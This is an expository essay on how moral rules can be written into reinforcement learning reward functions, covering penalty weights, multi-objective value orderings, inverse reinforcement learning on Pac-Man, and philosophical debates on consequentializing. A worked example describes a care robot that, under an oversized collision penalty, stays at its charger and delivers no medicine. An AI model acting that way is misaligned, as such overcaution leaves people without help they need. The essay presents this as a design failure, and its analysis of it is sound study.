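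The method adds a penalty when the agent is more likely than people to take an action that people almost never take. It adds a bonus when the agent is less likely than people to take an action that people nearly always take. Otherwise, the reward is unchanged. Both the penalty and the bonus are proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, so they shrink to zero as the agent learns to act as people do.

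In one experiment, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to fetch milk. There are 16 babies on the grid, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts it, and moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it. The designer's reward is 20 for the milk and −1 for every other step, with nothing for the babies, so all 48,620 shortest routes earn the same reward. With ethics shaping, the robot learned to hurt fewer babies and comfort more. It comforted more than the people it was learning from because it planned further ahead.

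However, these people were simulated. Wu and Lin programmed them to wander at random but avoid quiet babies and go to crying ones 95% of the time, so the data contained the right rules by design. Recordings of real people would also include jaywalking and ignoring beggars. The designer still has to scale the penalty and the bonus, and Wu and Lin report results for the settings that performed best.

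### From a moral value to a number

In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) object that learning from people aligns an agent with human habits, which may not be ethical. They think an agent must always follow some norms, such as not stealing an item it was sent to buy, and they want the designer to write down the rules for those norms.

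They define a moral value as a set of norms together with an evaluation of actions, from −1 for very blameworthy to 1 for very praiseworthy. They include the evaluation because norms alone can't distinguish acts that are good but not obligatory (supererogatory), such as giving to charity, from acts that are merely allowed. A prohibited act must have a negative evaluation, and an obligatory act must have an evaluation of zero or higher.

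The designer then converts both parts into rewards:

- The agent gets −1 for each norm it violates, either by doing something prohibited or by not doing something obligatory when it could have.
- The agent gets a bonus equal to the evaluation when it does something praiseworthy.
- Acts that are blameworthy but not prohibited get 0, so that the reward doesn't restrict the agent any further.

R_rules is the sum of these penalties and bonuses. A policy counts as ethical if it never violates a norm and collects as much bonus as any policy can. Among the ethical policies, the designer wants the one that does best at the agent's own task. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest λ that makes this policy optimal, because they want to change the agent's original reward as little as possible.

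Their example is the Public Civility Game, in which two agents are on their way to work and one finds rubbish blocking its path. That agent can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit the other agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. Its own reward is 20 when it is at its destination and −1 otherwise. A norm prohibits hitting the other agent with the rubbish, and using the bin has an evaluation of 1. Throwing the rubbish where nobody is standing is permitted but earns no extra reward.

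To find the weight, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues plot each policy as a point, with the return from the agent's own objective on one axis and the return from the ethical rules on the other. A weighted sum with positive weights can select only policies on the outer edge of this set of points, called the convex hull, and here only three policies lie on it.

| Policy | Own return | Return from rules | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 6 | Total, λ = 7.1 |
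|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throw the rubbish regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | 4.67 | 1.67 | 1.12 |
| Regimented: obey the norm | 1.43 | 0.12 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.28 |
| Ethical: use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 2.03 | 2.29 |

As λ rises, the best policy changes from unethical to regimented at about 5.2 and from regimented to ethical at 7. The last switch is always between the ethical policy and its neighbour on the edge, so the designer only has to compare those two. The ethical policy is worth 0.59 + 0.24λ and the regimented one 1.43 + 0.12λ. These are equal at λ = 7, and at any higher weight the ethical policy is the only optimal one. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose 7.1. With that weight, an agent using Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, settled on using the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

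Without the bonus, no penalty weight would make the agent prefer the bin to obeying the norm in the quickest way. Even with the bonus, the ethical policy is ahead by only 0.012 at λ = 7.1, so an agent that estimated its returns slightly wrongly could easily settle on the regimented policy. At λ = 20 the lead would be 1.56.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that the procedure always works if the decision process is finite and an ethical policy exists. Some finite weight λ then makes every optimal policy ethical, and the best of the ethical policies for the agent's own task. This is because a finite process has only finitely many deterministic policies. Each unethical one gains a limited amount for the agent and loses a definite amount under the rules, so a large enough λ makes the loss bigger than the gain for all of them. A designer who knows the whole environment in advance can therefore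 set a penalty that the agent can never gain enough to outweigh, contrary to a common objection.

The condition that an ethical policy exists is stronger than it sounds, because a single policy must violate no norm and also collect the largest possible bonus. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare the condition to the principle that "ought implies can". Suppose a care robot can take painkillers from one resident's cupboard, which a norm prohibits, and give them to two other residents in pain, which earns a bonus of 1 each time. The robot gets −1 + 2 = 1 from R_rules if it steals the painkillers and 0 if it leaves them. No policy meets the condition, and raising λ makes the theft more attractive. The designer could avoid this by making penalties much larger than bonuses, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues treat the two as equally important.

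They also set moral dilemmas aside, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. This is reasonable for true dilemmas, but the painkiller case isn't obviously one, since many people would say that the robot should just call a nurse.

### Several values in order

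Most people care about more than one value and think some are more important than others. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, start from a list of values in strict order, and add the agent's own goal to the list as the value of "achievement". Achievement may never come first, on the grounds that the end doesn't justify the means. The ethical policy is the one that does best on the top value and, among policies that tie on it, best on the next, and so on down the list. (An agent can also follow such an order directly, without weights, but it then needs more complicated learning algorithms.)

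They prove that weights can reproduce any such order in a finite process. With two values, the lower one gets a weight of 1. The weight of the higher one must exceed the largest ratio, for any policy, of what it gains on the lower value to what it gives up on the higher one. With three values, the designer first combines the lower two into a single reward in this way, then repeats the step with the top value.

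In one of their examples, four actions have rewards of (5, 4, −1), (1, −2, 8), (4, 3, 8) and (5, 3, 2) on three values. The third value matters most, then the first, then the second. The agent should choose (4, 3, 8), because it ties with (1, −2, 8) for the highest reward on the third value and has the higher reward of the two on the first. Weights of 10, 1 and 100 give it the highest weighted total, 843, with (1, −2, 8) second at 808. Weights of 3, 1 and 4 also work, giving the same two actions totals of 47 and 33.

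They then trained a simulated car to put pedestrian safety first, the comfort of a smooth road second and reaching its destination last. Hitting a pedestrian gives a reward of -10 for safety, hitting a bump gives -10 for comfort, and arriving gives 14. A car trained only to arrive gets a return of 10 on that objective, but its returns for safety and comfort total -27.5. The ethical policy loses nothing on safety or comfort and gets a return of 6 for its own objective. The weights that produce this policy are 1 for arriving, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, assuming the paper lists them in the same order as its rewards.

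The most important value can, in principle, have the smallest weight here because the car can satisfy safety and comfort completely and never has to trade one for the other. Each weight only has to be large enough that the car can't increase its total reward by hurrying. The weights therefore depend on this particular road and don't measure how much each value matters. On another road, where the car had to choose between hitting a bump and hitting a pedestrian, the same weights could lead it to hit the pedestrian.

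Recalculating the weights for each environment takes a lot of computation. On an artificial test problem with a grid of size 7, it took about 6 seconds with four values, 12 minutes with six and nearly 5 hours with seven. Almost every configuration with more than seven values took more than 10 hours. In a 2026 follow-up paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used the car again and found that its ethical behaviour changed with the order of the values.

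### A penalty works as a price

The shop from the first section shows what happens when the designer doesn't recalculate. If we ignore the small costs of time, the expected return is 60 − 100p for stealing the trinket, where p is now the probability of getting caught, and 30 for buying it. Stealing is better whenever p is below 0.3.

Suppose the designer adds a penalty of λ for theft, which applies whether or not the shop notices. The agent buys the trinket if λ is above 30 − 100p, which is 20 if the shop catches one thief in ten. The designer chooses 25, to be safe, and then sends the agent to a shop with a wider range of goods. Stealing any item lowers the agent's expected reward by 35, with 10 from punishment and 25 from the penalty. So the agent pays for items priced below 35 dollars and steals those priced above that, provided they are worth more than 35 to it. This is almost the reverse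 of how most people feel about theft, since they mind the loss of a car more than the loss of a trinket.

The penalty must also be larger if it applies unreliably. If the reward function detects only one theft in ten, the agent's expected loss per theft is only a tenth of λ, so λ must be 200 instead of 20 to protect the trinket. The economist Gary Becker analysed human crime similarly in 1968, treating deterrence as dependent on both the size and likelihood of punishment.

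People sometimes treat penalties as prices too. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teachers' extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and came to see it as a service they could buy. Another explanation they suggest is that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were late, and then learned that it was only a small fine.

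The parallel with reinforcement learning is only partial. In a fixed environment, raising the penalty for breaking a rule never makes an optimal agent break it more often. The parents could start coming late more often because they had another reason to be punctual, which the fine seems to have weakened. An agent whose only reason to keep the rule is the penalty has no other reason to weaken. It resembles the parents after the fine was introduced, when they weighed a known fine against the convenience of coming late.

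A designer can also avoid fixing the size of the penalty in advance. In *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), a program monitors how well the agent complies with norms, summarises this as the agent's "reputation", and weights the agent's rewards by it. Suppose that one theft cut the reputation from 1 to 0.8, and that it never recovered. An agent that expected to earn another 1,000 would then lose 200, but one that expected to earn another 50 would lose only 10. The penalty usefully grows with the reward the agent still expects, but an agent near the end of its work has little left to lose.

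### Why not a penalty of a million?

The designer could simply make λ enormous, which works in the shop. The agent can be certain of not stealing, so it pays or leaves, and in the trinket's case a penalty of a million has the same effect as a penalty of 31. A huge penalty doesn't harm an agent's best policy if the agent can be sure of keeping every rule and still do its job.

The penalty is harder to set when the agent's actions only change the probability of a violation. Suppose a care robot delivers medicine along a corridor, and a norm prohibits knocking residents over. Driving fast saves time worth 5 in reward but makes a collision slightly more likely. The robot will slow down only if the penalty λ times the added probability of a collision is greater than 5.

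| Extra chance of a collision | Rule weight needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | more than 5 |
| 1 in 10 | more than 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | more than 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | more than 5,000,000 |

This is the same ratio as in the proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, the agent's gain divided by its loss under the rules. The ratio is finite in any one finite environment, but no single weight is large enough for all of them. Delay also increases the penalty needed. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty that arrives 50 steps after the decision that caused it counts for about half a percent of its size, so it has to be nearly 200 times larger to have the same influence as an immediate one.

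Weights of this size also affect behavior the designer didn't mean to discourage. Suppose a robot earns 20 for a fast delivery, with a 0.3% chance of a collision, and 15 for a slow delivery, with a 0.2% chance. If it stays at its charger, it earns nothing and has no collisions.

| | λ = 1,000 | λ = 6,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver fast | **17** | 2 | −10 |
| Deliver slowly | 13 | **3** | −5 |
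| Stay at the charger | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The robot drives slowly, as the designer intended, only if λ is between 5,000 and 7,500. Above 7,500 it never leaves the charger, and nobody gets any medicine. If the chance of a collision on a fast delivery were 0.25% instead, no value of λ would make the robot drive slowly. Slow deliveries would earn more reward than fast ones only if λ were above 10,000, and more than staying at the charger only if λ were below 7,500. The robot would drive fast until λ reached 8,000 and stay at the charger above that.

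The theorem about ethical weights still holds in this example, but it guarantees only that the robot will stay at the charger, because that is the only policy that never violates the norm. If the designer adds a bonus for delivering medicine, no policy both collects the largest bonus and avoids every risk, so the theorem no longer applies. It also doesn't apply if residents might trip over the parked robot.

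So far we have assumed that the robot knows the probabilities. If it has to learn them, a large penalty makes learning very slow. At λ = 6,000, a slow delivery returns only 1 more than a fast one on average, while a single collision subtracts 6,000 from the return. A robot that simply averaged its results would need about 700,000 deliveries at each speed to be reasonably sure which was better, and would knock people over about 3,600 times. This is feasible only in a simulator. The robot may also stop making deliveries too early. If it hits somebody once in its first ten slow deliveries, its average return is −585, and unless the designer makes it keep exploring, it will stay at the charger from then on.

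Residents need their medicine, and care homes accept risks of this sort every day, so the robot is not clearly right to stay where it is to avoid a 1 in 500 chance of knocking over a frail old man. A λ of 7,500 implies that one collision is as bad as 500 slow deliveries are good. The designer should be able to defend that comparison, and someone who chose a huge number just to be safe hasn't considered it.

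A better solution is to attach the rule to the risky action instead of the accident. If the norm prohibits driving above walking pace near residents, a fast delivery violates it every time, so any λ above 5 is enough, and slow deliveries incur no penalty. Traffic law has speed limits as well as penalties for hitting people for the same reason. However, someone still has to decide which actions are too risky, and a speed limit gives the robot no reason to brake when a resident steps out in front of it. The designer therefore still needs a penalty for the collision itself, and its size is as hard to choose as before.

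### Setting the numbers by hand

Few designers do calculations like these. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, describe the normal practice as trial and error, in which programmers choose numbers, see what the agent does and adjust. They cite a review of research on self-driving cars that found collision penalties ranging from −10 to −1,000. They also cite a study in which experts needed four attempts on average to write a good reward function for a 4-by-4 grid.

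Rigley and colleagues compared this practice with an alternative they call modelled ethics, in which the reward comes from a mathematical model that specialists in the field already use. They simulated drones on three missions: dropping aid after a disaster, crossing a game reserve without scaring the animals, and taking a defibrillator to somebody in cardiac arrest. They built five grids of 20 by 20 squares for each mission. For every grid, a programmer wrote five reward functions by hand, one after another, and the researchers also tested one based on a model, for a total of 90 experiments.

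| Mission | Measure | Drones with a modelled reward, compared with hand-set ones |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | Total predicted damage on the drone's route | Better than the hand-set average in 4 of 5 grids |
| Game reserve | Disturbance to wildlife | None in any grid; hand-set drones often caused some |
| Defibrillator | Patient's expected chance of survival | Better than the hand-set average overall, equal to the best |

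The hand-set drones' results varied a lot with the numbers the programmer chose. In the game reserve, the programmer first gave 100 for reaching the destination and −10 for scaring animals away, so arriving offset ten disturbances. A penalty of −50 and a reward of 10 for arriving worked best, but the hand-set drones as a group still disturbed significantly more wildlife than the modelled one.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the programmer. The hand-set average includes early attempts that nobody sensible would use, and in the disaster mission some hand-set drones did better than the modelled one. For the disaster and defibrillator missions, Rigley and colleagues also measured success with the same formulas that the modelled drones were maximising. They acknowledge that there was only one programmer. The models also didn't remove all the arbitrary numbers, since each modelled drone still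 got a hand-chosen reward of 50 for reaching its destination.

Still, a model can supply details that are very hard to guess, such as how quickly the chance of survival falls with delay. In the formula Rigley and colleagues used for cardiac arrest, that chance is 0.549 times the delay in minutes to the power of −0.584. It falls from about 55% after one minute to 37% after two, but by less than one percentage point between the tenth minute and the eleventh, so a flat penalty for each minute of delay would be badly inaccurate. Models like this help more with R_others than with R_rules, because they are good at predicting harm, such as how much a theft costs the shopkeeper, but have no formula for how wrong it is to steal.

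## Rules and preferences once both are numbers

A designer can choose a λ that stops the agent from stealing without having a formula for how wrong stealing is. Another designer could leave out the rule and raise w instead. The two agents may then behave identically, in which case an observer could not tell which one has a rule against theft.

### Two agents that pay

An invented example shows how this happens. The same shop now catches one thief in twenty. Leaving aside the small costs of time, stealing the trinket has an expected return of 60 − 5 = 55 for the agent's own goal, and buying it for 30 dollars has a return of 30. One agent has a rule weight of 26 and a social weight of 0. The other has no rule but has a social weight of 0.9 on whatever the shopkeeper loses, normally the price of the item.

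| Situation | Rule weight 26 | Social weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Price 30, shopkeeper would lose 30 | Steal 29, buy 30: **buys** | Steal 28, buy 30: **buys** |
| Price 45, shopkeeper would lose 45 | Steal 29, buy 15: **steals** | Steal 14.5, buy 15: **buys** |
| Price 30, shopkeeper would lose nothing | Steal 29, buy 30: **buys** | Steal 55, buy 30: **steals** |

When the price rises to 45, the agent with the rule steals, because its penalty for stealing stays the same. The other agent still buys, because the shopkeeper's loss has risen too. If a supplier replaces stolen stock for free, so that the shopkeeper loses nothing, the agent with the rule buys and the other steals.

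For any weights, stealing earns 55 − λ − wL, where L is the shopkeeper's loss. At the original price, the agent buys whenever λ + 30w is above 25. Watching it buy a thousand trinkets at that price shows only that its weights meet this condition, which many pairs do, including a rule weight λ of 13 with a social weight w of 0.45. A tester can narrow the range by changing the prices and losses. If the agent still pays the original price when the shopkeeper would lose nothing from a theft, λ must be above 25. If it also steals when the price and the loss are both 45, λ + 45w must be below 40, so w must be below a third.

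But no test could distinguish the agent with the rule from a third agent that has no rule and simply finds stealing unpleasant. The third agent's designer subtracts the 26 within R_own, so its total reward, and therefore its behaviour, is the same as the second's in every possible shop. Once we add up the terms, a rule against theft is equivalent to a particular amount of distaste for theft.

### What norms have that preferences lack

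Ruth, the care worker, can like the garden bench a lot or a little, but the home either forbids smoking in the lounge or it doesn't. Knoks and Slavkovik also take from the philosopher Selim Berker the point that good and bad have a neutral point between them, so something that isn't good may be indifferent, whereas an action that isn't right is wrong. Murder is a more serious wrong than shoplifting, but we can explain that by how bad or blameworthy each act is, without saying that one is more forbidden. Norms that work like aspirations fit this picture less well. The −1 in R_rules is all-or-nothing in this way, but the sum isn't, because it counts a theft the same as any other loss of 26.

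Norms also have exceptions. Suppose the home lets a dying resident smoke in her own room. A carer who lights her cigarette breaks no rule, but a carer who lets a man smoke indoors because he is making a terrible fuss does, even if it is the sensible thing to do. A designer can write the exception into R_rules by setting the penalty to 0 for the dying resident. For the man making a fuss, the agent incurs the penalty but gains more than it loses. The agent lights the cigarette in both cases, and we can't tell from its total reward whether the rule didn't apply or was outweighed.

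Permissions are harder to encode. The home expressly permits smoking in the garden, so the old man can cite the rule if a carer tries to stop him, which he couldn't do if the home had no rule about the garden. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called these strong and weak permission, and a reward function that only penalises violations gives both a 0. A permission also usually leaves people free to choose something other than the best option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives an example in which you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild headache. Taking the aspirin yourself relieves more pain, but you may give it to the stranger. An agent that maximises a sum has this freedom only when options tie for the highest total.

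Breaking a norm often creates new duties. In a standard example that Knoks and Slavkovik use, you miss a dinner you promised to a friend because you stopped to save a drowning child. Saving the child was right, but the promise was still a reason to go to the dinner, which helps explain why you feel you should apologise. Logicians call a duty that arises only from a breach a contrary-to-duty obligation. A penalty doesn't create one. Once the agent with the rule has stolen the 45-dollar trinket, it has lost the penalty of 26 whatever it does next, so going back to pay would only lose it another 45. The agent with the social weight wouldn't go back either if it had somehow stolen the trinket, because paying would lose it 45 and it would value the shopkeeper's gain at only 40.5.

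The designer could add a further penalty for each day the debt remains unpaid, provided the state includes a record of the theft. A bonus for repaying would be riskier, since a large enough bonus would make it worthwhile to steal and then repay.

People can also cite norms as reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik draw on the philosopher Daniel Whiting's idea that reasons explain why somebody ought to do something, justify doing it, and guide the person who is deciding. An agent trained on a sum can explain only that its action maximised the reward, which Knoks and Slavkovik consider uninformative. A designer who stores the terms separately can give a better explanation, such as that the agent would have stolen the trinket if not for the 26. Some researchers also build agents around explicit reasons. The shopkeeper deciding whether to trust the agent with more expensive stock needs this information,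 which the total doesn't contain.

### Where right and wrong fit

Knoks and Slavkovik ask which moral terms can sensibly apply to each part of a reinforcement learning system. They consider good and bad, right and wrong, reasons, and fittingness, which means responding to a situation in a way that "gets things right". For example, it is fitting to donate to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying, but not because most of the doctors have brown eyes.

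| Part of the system | Good or bad | Right or wrong | Fitting or unfitting | Reason for or against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action in a state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reward | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A reward comes in degrees, so it can't itself be right or wrong. An action is right if the optimal policy includes it, so an action with a negative reward can still be right if it leads to higher rewards later.

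The entries for fittingness look too generous. A policy specifies only what the agent does in each state, and both donors do the same thing in the same state. If fittingness depends on why someone acts, as the example suggests, an act can belong to the optimal policy without being fitting.

Even the terms that do apply to rewards fit them awkwardly. Smoking a cigarette is good because it gives pleasure and bad because it harms your health, while going for a run is bad because it is uncomfortable and good because it improves your health. A single reward can represent only one respect in which an action is good or bad. Knoks and Slavkovik also expect reasons to differ in kind, which would make them more than numbers that we can always add up.

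Their main requirement is that morality should have a reward function separate from the agent's self-interest. In the shop, if we judge by R_rules alone, the optimal policy never steals, so theft is wrong at any price, and both buying the trinket and leaving without it are right. If we judge by the combined reward with a rule weight of 26, the optimal policy at a price of 45 includes stealing, so theft counts as right. The designer can still use the combined reward to train the agent, but not to decide whether it behaved well.

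By this standard, Knoks and Slavkovik prefer the ordered list of values that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use, because several reward functions allow for several kinds of moral reason. They object that the order is the same in every situation. The child's life matters more than the dinner, but in other situations a promise might matter more than somebody's welfare. A weighted sum handles this better than a strict order. With suitable weights, an agent would break its promise to save a child but keep it when the only alternative was to save a stranger from a slight chill. Knoks and Slavkovik also think the agent's own achievement is a matter of self-interest and should not be among the moral values, where it can rank above some of them.

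### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, tried to use examples to teach an agent playing Pac-Man a rule against eating ghosts. Later researchers called the result "vegan" Pac-Man. In the game, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Eating a special capsule scares the ghosts for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for extra points.

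To produce the examples, Noothigattu and colleagues trained a player on the game's ordinary rewards plus a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost. They made it move at random 3% of the time, to imitate human error, and recorded 100 demonstrations. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the recordings. The last column below shows the inferred weights multiplied by about 958, so that their sizes add up to the same total as the game's rewards.

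| Event | Reward in the game | Weight inferred from the demonstrations | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +0.00284 | +3 |
| Winning | +500 | +0.05507 | +53 |
| Eating a scared ghost | +200 | −0.97059 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −0.23434 | −225 |

The inferred reward penalises eating ghosts about four times as much as losing the game. But it also rewards eating dots and winning, because the demonstrator was trying to win. An agent trained on it alone ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored an average of 1,269, out of a possible 1,370 without eating ghosts. An agent trained on the ordinary rewards averaged 1,676.

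Noothigattu and colleagues combined these two agents with a program they call an orchestrator, which chooses at each step whether to follow the constrained policy or the ordinary one. The orchestrator learns from a blend of the two rewards, including the future reward that each policy expects. A mixing weight between 0 and 1 sets the share of the constrained reward. (They call this weight λ, but it isn't the rule weight.) Enough ordinary reward can again outweigh the rule, and the mixing weight determines how much is enough. At 0.215 or below, the agent ate a lot of ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. If we ignore future rewards, eating a ghost is worth 200 in the ordinary reward and −930 in the constrained one, so the two should cancel out at a mixing weight of about 0.18, fairly close to where the agent's behavior changed.

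Above the threshold, the orchestrator learned to use the constrained policy whenever a ghost was scared and the ordinary policy otherwise. This makes sense because Pac-Man can break the rule only when a ghost is scared. Noothigattu and colleagues combined policies, instead of adding the rewards together before training, so that an observer could see which policy was in control. But when the constrained policy makes a move, the observer still can't tell whether Pac-Man is avoiding a ghost or going for a dot.

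Knoks and Slavkovik discuss the shorter version of the paper, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019). They object that the inferred reward mixes points with intended moral penalties, so it represents neither morality nor self-interest, and they conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the agent's behaviour moral. They are right about the mixture. We can still check whether Pac-Man kept the rule by counting the ghosts it ate, but then the standard comes from the people who chose the rule, not from anything the agent learned.

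We also can't easily remove the points afterwards, because the inferred reward doesn't shrink the game's rewards for dots, wins and losses by the same factor. Relative to the game's rewards, its weight for losing is about four times as large as its weight for winning, so it isn't simply the game's reward scaled down with a ghost penalty added.

As a check, Noothigattu and colleagues also ran their method on recordings of ordinary play. The inferred reward made eating a ghost worth twice as much as winning, whereas in the game winning is worth two and a half times as much as eating a ghost. They still consider the two reward functions almost equivalent, because they lead to nearly the same best policy. This is reasonable if the aim is to copy the behaviour, but it means we can learn little from the behaviour about whether winning or eating ghosts matters more.

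Different norms can also produce the same behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) replaced the "vegan" ban on eating ghosts with a more complex set of norms that define benevolence and require Pac-Man to be benevolent. Pac-Man behaved the same way under both. His behavior would presumably differ in a game with other ways to hurt a ghost.

*Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018), a related paper by two of the Pac-Man researchers, raises the question of how to weight subjective preferences relative to ethical boundaries, which assumes that a boundary has a weight.

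### Turning any moral theory into a ranking

Some philosophers think this assumption is harmless. Consequentialism is the view that an action is right if no alternative has a better outcome, and most people who believe in strict rules reject it. But a consequentialist may count anything as part of an outcome, including the fact that somebody broke a promise. In 1993 James Dreier described a simple method of counting whatever is relevant about an action, according to a given moral theory, as part of its consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, any outcome with a broken promise ranks below any outcome without one. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing Moral Theories*, argues that the method works for any plausible theory.

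Philosophers call this consequentializing, and they do it for different reasons. Some, like Portmore, want a better version of consequentialism. Dreier wants to show that the difference between the two sorts of theory is unimportant, because theories that always agree about what is right are the same theory in different notation, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar does it for convenience, so he can apply decision theory to a theory of duties when people don't know what their actions will lead to. A designer who writes a rule into a reward function does much the same as Lazar.

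The recipe produces a ranking, which isn't always usable as a reward. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which becomes roughly an infinite disvalue that each agent assigns to its own lies. In reinforcement learning, any option with a tiny chance of a lie would then have an expected return of minus infinity. If every option carried some chance of a lie, the agent would have no basis for choosing a 1% chance over a 99% chance.

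Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that the recipe has limits even for rankings. He represents a moral theory as a function that selects the right actions from any set of alternatives, and proves that the theory amounts to maximising a single good exactly when it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** the same outcomes are right for everyone to choose.
- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one alternative is always right.
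- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any other choice where x is available.

Brown's example of a theory without agent neutrality comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose that unless you kill one innocent person, somebody else will kill two. If we treat violations of rights as bad outcomes to minimise, which Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights", you should kill the one. Nozick thinks that rights are instead side constraints, which limit what you may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing the number of killings. So neither of you may kill. Since you each have a different aim, there is no single good that you should both maximise. Nathan Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, replies that a consequentialist can accept such constraints while holding that outcomes have the same value for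 everyone.

This difficulty is easier to avoid in a reward function than in a moral theory, because a reward function belongs to one agent. If R_rules subtracts 1 for every killing by anyone, the agent gets −1 for killing and −2 for refusing, so it kills. If R_rules subtracts 1 only for the agent's own killings, the agent gets −1 for killing and 0 for refusing, so it refuses.

But the agent still adds up its own violations over time. Suppose a care robot can break one promise now to avoid breaking two later. With a discount factor of 0.9, it breaks the promise now if the other two would be broken within six steps, because together they count as at least 1.06 violations now. If they would be broken seven steps later, they count as 0.96, and the robot keeps its promise. Someone who believes in side constraints would say the robot should keep its promise in either case. Whether it does depends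 on the discount factor, which the designer probably chose for unrelated reasons.

Moral dilemmas are a more serious obstacle. Some theories with absolute prohibitions imply that every available action can be wrong, for example if you have made two promises that you can't both keep. An agent that maximises a number always has a best option among finitely many, and if we call that option right, the dilemma disappears. Martin Peterson has suggested a cyclic ranking, in which every option ranks below some other, but no assignment of numbers can produce such a ranking. Brown doesn't see this as a problem because he finds dilemmas implausible. Nozick's constraints don't create dilemmas. Course notes from Pomona College describe a sheriff who must not kill an innocent person to save others. On Nozick's view, he may save them by other means but isn't required to, so his duties don't conflict.

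Brown's examples of theories without dominance include satisficing, the view that an action is right if it is good enough. Suppose that "good enough" means producing at least 80% of the greatest well-being available. If the alternatives produce 120, 100 and 80, the first two are right and the third is wrong. If they produce 100, 80 and 60, the option that produces 80 is right. No fixed ranking can reproduce both results, because 100 is available in both cases but 80 is right only in the second. A reward function can reproduce them if the state lists the actions available to the agent. The designer gives a reward of 0 to every action that is right in that state and −1 to every other action.

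This trick works for many other theories too, as long as the state contains everything that is relevant under the theory. But the designer has to know what is right in every state before writing the reward function. The numbers are then only a record of those answers, and they don't help the agent with a case the designer didn't think of.

Paul Hurley argues that the recipe fails more widely, even for standard theories such as Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics. One reason he gives is that it can leave out features of an action that are relevant in those theories, and the recast theory then gives different verdicts from the original.

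### How much a constraint can bear

Nozick's constraints seem to need an infinite penalty, but the case for making them absolute is weaker than the case for having them. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Rights might limit what we may do for good ends but still give way when enough is at stake. Many people think you may not kill one person to save two, but aren't so sure about killing one to save a million. A finite λ appears to represent this view quite well, since it protects a right up to a point.

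The combined reward wrongly lets every kind of gain outweigh a rule at the same threshold. A doctor may break a patient's confidence to prevent a murder, but not to sell the story to a newspaper, however much the newspaper pays. Yet if the rule has a weight of 26, a financial gain of 27 for the doctor outweighs it just as a weighted gain of 27 for other people does.

The philosopher Joseph Raz explained this by arguing that a rule is partly a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The rule of confidentiality excludes the newspaper's money from consideration, whatever the amount, but not the threat of murder. Similarly, an honest customer in the shop treats the price as a reason to buy the trinket or leave it, but not as a reason to steal it, and so never weighs the 45-dollar saving against the wrongness of theft. A designer could imitate this with a penalty that grows with the agent's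 own gain from breaking the rule and always cancels it. The penalty would then no longer be a fixed weight, and the designer would have to decide separately which gains the rule excludes.

### Whether matching verdicts is enough

The shopkeeper might reasonably say that none of this matters as long as the agent pays. Dreier makes this point more carefully, arguing that if two theories imply the same verdict on every possible action, no disagreement remains between them.

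An old objection is that the recast theory gives the wrong explanation. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross both held that if broken promises are bad, that is because breaking a promise is wrong, not the reverse. Portmore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also reports an objection from Christopher Howard. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Howard thinks you should refuse because of the value of the person you would be killing. A consequentialist who says you should prefer an outcome in which you haven't killed anyone seems to be telling you to protect your own moral record. Portmore replies that the victim's value can be the reason you should prefer that outcome, so the consequentialist can accept Howard's explanation and add a step.

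Portmore's reply works for a person who knows why they have the preference, but a penalty of 26 doesn't include the designer's reason for adding it. The agent learns the same policy whether the designer added the penalty out of respect for the shopkeeper's rights or because the shop's insurer insisted.

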